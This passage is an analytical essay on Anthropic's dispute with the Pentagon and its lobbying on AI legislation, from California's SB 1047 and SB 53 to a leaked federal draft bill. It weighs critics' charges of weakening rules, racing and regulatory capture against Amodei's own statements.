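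Wiblin accepts much of Thompson's argument as a prediction but thinks Thompson moves from what powerful states tend to do to what everyone else should accept. He also doubts that fear of a rival power explains what the Pentagon did. A government that feared a rival would deal with the whole industry, try to keep the technology out of China's hands, and ask Congress for new powers. This government instead singled out the company that had worked most closely with it and offered similar work to a competitor. Lin's findings support him. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential days before he declared it a risk, and officials were soon discussing how to use Mythos.

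Patel disputes the nuclear comparison. He agrees that no government would tolerate a private company with a monopoly on nuclear weapons and a veto over their use. But he argues that a bomb does one thing, while AI is more like industrialisation, which changed the whole economy and also produced terrible weapons. Free societies regulated those weapons without giving the state a right to every factory. He adds that the Pentagon could have contracted with any of about half a dozen competitors.

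These replies defeat Thompson's argument as a justification, but it holds up rather well as a warning to Amodei. An executive who tells governments that his product may come to resemble nuclear material should expect them to treat him as a security problem, and some will do it clumsily. Thompson stuck to this view in a later piece, summarised in Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War*, where he called the administration "very likely wrong about Fable" but held Anthropic ultimately responsible. The government imposed export controls on Fable and another Anthropic model, Mythos, in June 2026.

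Wiblin also rejected Thompson's suggestion that resistance was futile. Recording on 25 March, he predicted that Anthropic would probably win an early injunction, and it won one the next day. He hoped that victory in court would protect the whole industry from this kind of pressure. The September ruling has made such protection much less certain, and if it stands, Anthropic's resistance will have helped create a precedent against the industry.

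### Whether Hegseth's demand was a legitimate process

None of the three critics relies on the 2023 interview. Andreessen mocked supporters of AI regulation as a group, Luckey wrote about military contracts, and Thompson answered the remark at Davos. Even Patel, discussing who should choose an AI's values, cites his February 2026 conversation with Amodei. The critics' arguments therefore don't show that Anthropic broke with what Amodei said in 2023.

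Hegseth's demand falls well short of the process Amodei described in those remarks, one shared by builders, elected authorities and the people affected. Hegseth is an appointed official who answers to an elected president, and he gave Anthropic three days to accept a term he had already decided on. The people whom the surveillance limit protected had no part in the decision.

Critics can reply that "all lawful uses" is itself a democratic standard, because Congress makes the laws and can ban any use it dislikes. Stratechery makes this point by asking what the standard should be if not the law. Amodei's answer that the law is out of date doesn't fully address this, because legislators sometimes leave a practice legal on purpose, and a company can't easily tell that apart from neglect. Anthropic's refusal, like Hegseth's demand, did not follow the process Amodei described in 2023, since one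 company had decided alone where the limits should be.

Anthropic's refusal bound only those who used Claude, and the Pentagon could avoid it by changing supplier, while Hegseth's announcement was meant to bind every company that does business with the military. This narrower reach makes Anthropic's refusal easier to defend, but doesn't make it a substitute for legislation.

Amodei more or less conceded this to CBS News. He said it was Congress's job to set such limits, and that it was "not tenable" in the long term for a company and the Pentagon to argue about them. He said Anthropic would keep its position in the meantime because Congress moves slowly. The interviewer asked how Congress would catch up with a technology that keeps accelerating. He replied that it only had to catch up once, because there were only a few important issues.

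That was optimistic. By June he was asking for legislation on several more issues, and a company that acts as a stopgap whenever the law falls behind could be doing so for a long time. He also didn't say in the interview what Anthropic would do if Congress expressly authorised the surveillance he objects to. The company could still decline to sell, as any supplier can, but it could no longer say it was waiting for the law to catch up.

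## The charge that Anthropic weakens the rules and keeps the decisions

In July 2023 Amodei asked the Senate to make new AI models pass safety tests before release. A year later, Anthropic asked California lawmakers to remove from a state bill most of the powers that applied before a disaster. People who accuse the company of weakening the rules it asks for have a fair case on that bill, and a stronger one on a federal draft that leaked in October 2026. Anthropic's actions in between make it hard to believe that it only pretends to want regulation.

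### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to safety-test models that cost more than $100 million and plan how to shut them down. California's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*. An early version would also have set up a Frontier Model Division, a state office to issue safety guidance.

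In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic objected to the state choosing precautions against hypothetical catastrophes. It urged lawmakers to "focus the bill on holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Vox that this was like forbidding the Food and Drug Administration to require clinical trials. He also accused Anthropic of proposing amendments that touched every committee's remit, which would give each one another chance to kill the bill.

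Anthropic got much of what it wanted. Lawmakers dropped the Division and narrowed the state's power to enforce the bill before harm occurred. But they gave some of the Division's powers to another state agency, which could set binding requirements for auditors. On 21 August, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". He liked that companies would have to adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, and that their liability would depend partly on the plan. He still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before harm. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

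Amodei gave his own account in a post on 7 December 2026, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) covered in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He said that in 2024 he thought the bill was almost certain to be vetoed unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. So he sketched several alternative structures for it, discussed them with Wiener's team, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and phoned Newsom to repeat Anthropic's position. On this account he was trying to save the bill, the opposite of what Tegmark suspected.

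The account plausibly explains why Anthropic negotiated, but not why it asked for those particular changes. In July the company objected to early enforcement on principle, which is hard to reconcile with what Amodei had told the Senate.

Amodei explains the change better in his June 2026 essay. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law could easily have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. He says Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. When the company fixed a list of requirements in advance, trivial items were likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list at all. A law is harder to rewrite than a company's own policy.

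This is a good argument against putting detailed tests into a statute. It is weaker against the Frontier Model Division, because an office that issues guidance can revise it as evidence comes in. Anthropic feared that the office would be too prescriptive, and a new agency might well have been. But the argument supports a more flexible regulator at least as well as it supports having none.

### What Anthropic backed in 2025

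Anthropic (2025) endorsed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 8 September. The law makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and fines companies that break their published commitments. Anthropic contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

Supporting SB 53 put little burden on Anthropic, which said the law formalised what it and other leading developers already did. Anthropic still wanted the law because competition might otherwise tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Preventing those cuts is a real, if modest, benefit.

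*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Amodei's defenders can cite this as evidence that only modest laws could pass, and his critics can reply that lobbying by AI companies is part of the reason.

Anthropic's opposition to a federal freeze on state AI laws is better evidence of sincerity, because a company that mainly wanted to escape regulation would have welcomed the freeze. Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times* in June 2025, eight months before he discussed it with Patel. In his December 2026 post, he said Anthropic had since pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in five other states, including Florida and Tennessee, and had helped pass the country's strongest law, in Illinois. Anthropic also funded opponents of Leading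 the Future, a political group that fights AI regulation.

### The June proposal and the leaked draft

Anthropic's June 2026 framework, published with Amodei's essay, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to Quartz (2026), it would apply only to developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) dates its last edit to 29 September. The draft kept the compute threshold and a $500 million revenue test but changed most of the terms that determine whether anyone could stop a dangerous model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its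 ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe those terms. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reports Anthropic's June position on state law.

| | June 2026 proposal | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model | The government | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitioned it; no other agency or official could suspend a model |
| On what showing | An unacceptable risk in one of four areas, in light of an outside assessment | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
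| Who could evaluate models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| State laws | No override without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks | Override of state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and of state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

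A court order would halt a model for 45 days. Before granting one, the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since it would be Commerce's main argument, but the omission still favours the developer.

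Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition prevents a developer from paying for a favorable result, but not from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time. An earlier, stricter House draft from June would have had a federal official license and oversee the evaluators, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

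Other federal proposals would also override state law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) had called that House draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much state law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would override California's SB 53 and similar laws. But Anthropic's draft went further, because it would bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

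The draft also gave Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Judged by Anthropic's own stated views, this is the draft's worst feature. Amodei argued against early laws because fixed requirements become outdated, and when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 it said regulators should be able to update the rules.

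Hashim thinks the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its security rules and in how it handled automated AI research and models that escape containment. The draft also included a court check against political favouritism. In his June essay, Amodei had asked for protection against such favouritism without saying what form it should take. Anthropic had good reason to want that protection after its dispute with the Pentagon.

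The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the check came at the wrong stage. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he argues that some AI disasters can't be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards. A company facing a vindictive official would lose some time and revenue, but it would still get its hearing. That seems better than making Commerce win a lawsuit while a catastrophe is imminent.

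### How Anthropic has revised its position

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded within days in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. He said the draft put the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. He promised to rewrite the section on state law to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended the use of courts but agreed that the standard of proof must not be so demanding that the government could never block a model in a real emergency. He said the damage and casualty thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to revisit them.

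In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined tougher legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. It would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems by themselves. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei on state law as saying that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling". States could go further in most areas, and complying with the law would not shield a company from lawsuits. This position on state law is nearly the opposite of the leaked draft's, although the essay is an early outline and not a bill.

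Bullock was not satisfied, and wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about safety legislation but that it was time to judge the company by its actions. This prompted Amodei's December post. Amodei took responsibility for the draft, said it should not have looked like a complete bill, and admitted that its override of state law was too broad. He said he had never read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. For a real bill, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that, by his account, the team had gone beyond its intended task.

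This fits awkwardly with Anthropic's first response. In October, a spokesperson had told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and called them sensible policies for Congress to act on. The spokesperson may have been defending the bill's ideas rather than its wording. But a congressional office that receives a bill from a company will reasonably assume the company wants it.

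Amodei's change of position doesn't by itself show bad faith. He backed transparency in 2025 and asked for binding rules in 2026, after Mythos Preview had shown what models could do to computer security. An honest person would respond to new evidence this way, and the change went against Anthropic's commercial interest in having fewer rules. The leaked draft is harder to explain as a response to evidence, because Anthropic was still editing it after a summer of AI incidents and it was weaker than the company's June proposal. Carelessness probably accounts for some of this, but most of the mistakes favoured developers, and careless mistakes ought to go against developers about as often.

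### The charge of racing

Mikhail Samin and other safety advocates add that Anthropic kept racing to build the systems it warns about. Amodei said in 2023 that the company would support government-enforced limits on scaling. Building larger models while nobody enforces a limit adds to the danger the limit was supposed to reduce, though it doesn't strictly break that promise.

Amodei's defence is what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and competition pushes the others to copy them. When recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that pausing AI altogether is neither feasible nor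 desirable.

He also concedes the critics' main premise, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He grants in a footnote that the strategy still works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz makes good use of both admissions. If the industry's best practices are still inadequate, as he believes, then speeding everyone up to spread them is a poor trade. Nobody can settle the matter by observation, because there is no AI industry without Anthropic to compare with this one.

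### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of regulatory capture, meaning that it used fear of AI to obtain rules that would hurt smaller companies. After Amodei's December post, critics online made similar accusations. One user, Alexey Fateev, asked why the head of a private AI company was drafting American law and said Amodei wanted control over who could develop AI. Others thought Amodei was trying to suppress open-source models that threaten Anthropic's business.

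Sacks thinks Anthropic's rules are too strict, while the safety advocates think they are too weak. Both could be wrong, but criticism from both sides doesn't show that Anthropic is right.

The claim about small companies is weak. SB 53 exempts startups, and the June framework would cover only developers with very large revenues or research budgets. Those rules would apply to OpenAI and Google, which can afford to comply as easily as Anthropic can.

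The worry about open models has more merit. Anthropic's June proposal would let the government reverse a release, which is possible when a company runs the model on its own servers. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall them, so a developer of large open models would face a risk that Anthropic doesn't. A rule with that effect could still be justified, because a dangerous model is worse if nobody can recall it. But Anthropic would gain commercially from such a rule, and lawmakers should bear that in mind when they take its advice.

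Fateev's question about who drafts the law is also fair. Companies routinely send lawmakers suggested wording, and some congressional offices had asked Anthropic for it. But Anthropic seems to have unusual influence. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with the company put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). Anthropic may have been holding out for a stronger bill or a weaker one. Either way, no member of the public can hold up a Senate bill, though the process Amodei described in 2023 gave the public a part alongside AI's builders and elected authorities.

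### The case for nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman concluded in October 2026 that AI companies should be nationalised. Regulation leaves the companies with money and expertise they can use to shape the rules that bind them, and public ownership would deal with that problem. It would also take decisions about powerful AI away from unelected executives.

However, nationalisation would give those decisions to whoever runs the government. Amodei replies that a state with sole control of the best AI could use it against its own citizens, and the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted lawful use suggests he has reason to worry. The faults of the leaked draft don't justify nationalisation either, because Congress could fix most of them by licensing the evaluators and letting the government act before it goes to court.

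### Who decides in the meantime

No American law yet sets up the testing and blocking system that Amodei proposed in June, so developers still make most of the important decisions. In April 2026, Anthropic alone chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software, through Project Glasswing. It had a reasonable basis for holding the model back. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, though a less clear gain in finding them. But an organisation that Anthropic left out had no regulator to appeal to. Neither the June proposal nor the leaked draft would change that, because both deal with stopping dangerous models rather than deciding who gets access to useful ones.

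Anthropic does not keep all the decisions. In June, the government used export controls to cut off access to two of the company's later models. Mowshowitz calls this a terrible, ad hoc method and would prefer a formal power that companies could quickly challenge. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, which lets outsiders see far more of what it does. But that commitment is voluntary, and Anthropic could withdraw it unless a law required it.

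Under the terms published in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to elect Anthropic directors. That power matters more now that Anthropic has listed its shares, which it did in November 2026, because public investors may press for faster releases and the trustees have no financial stake in how quickly models are released. A board chosen by the trustees could hold back a model that shareholders wanted to sell, though the decision would still be made by one company's board.
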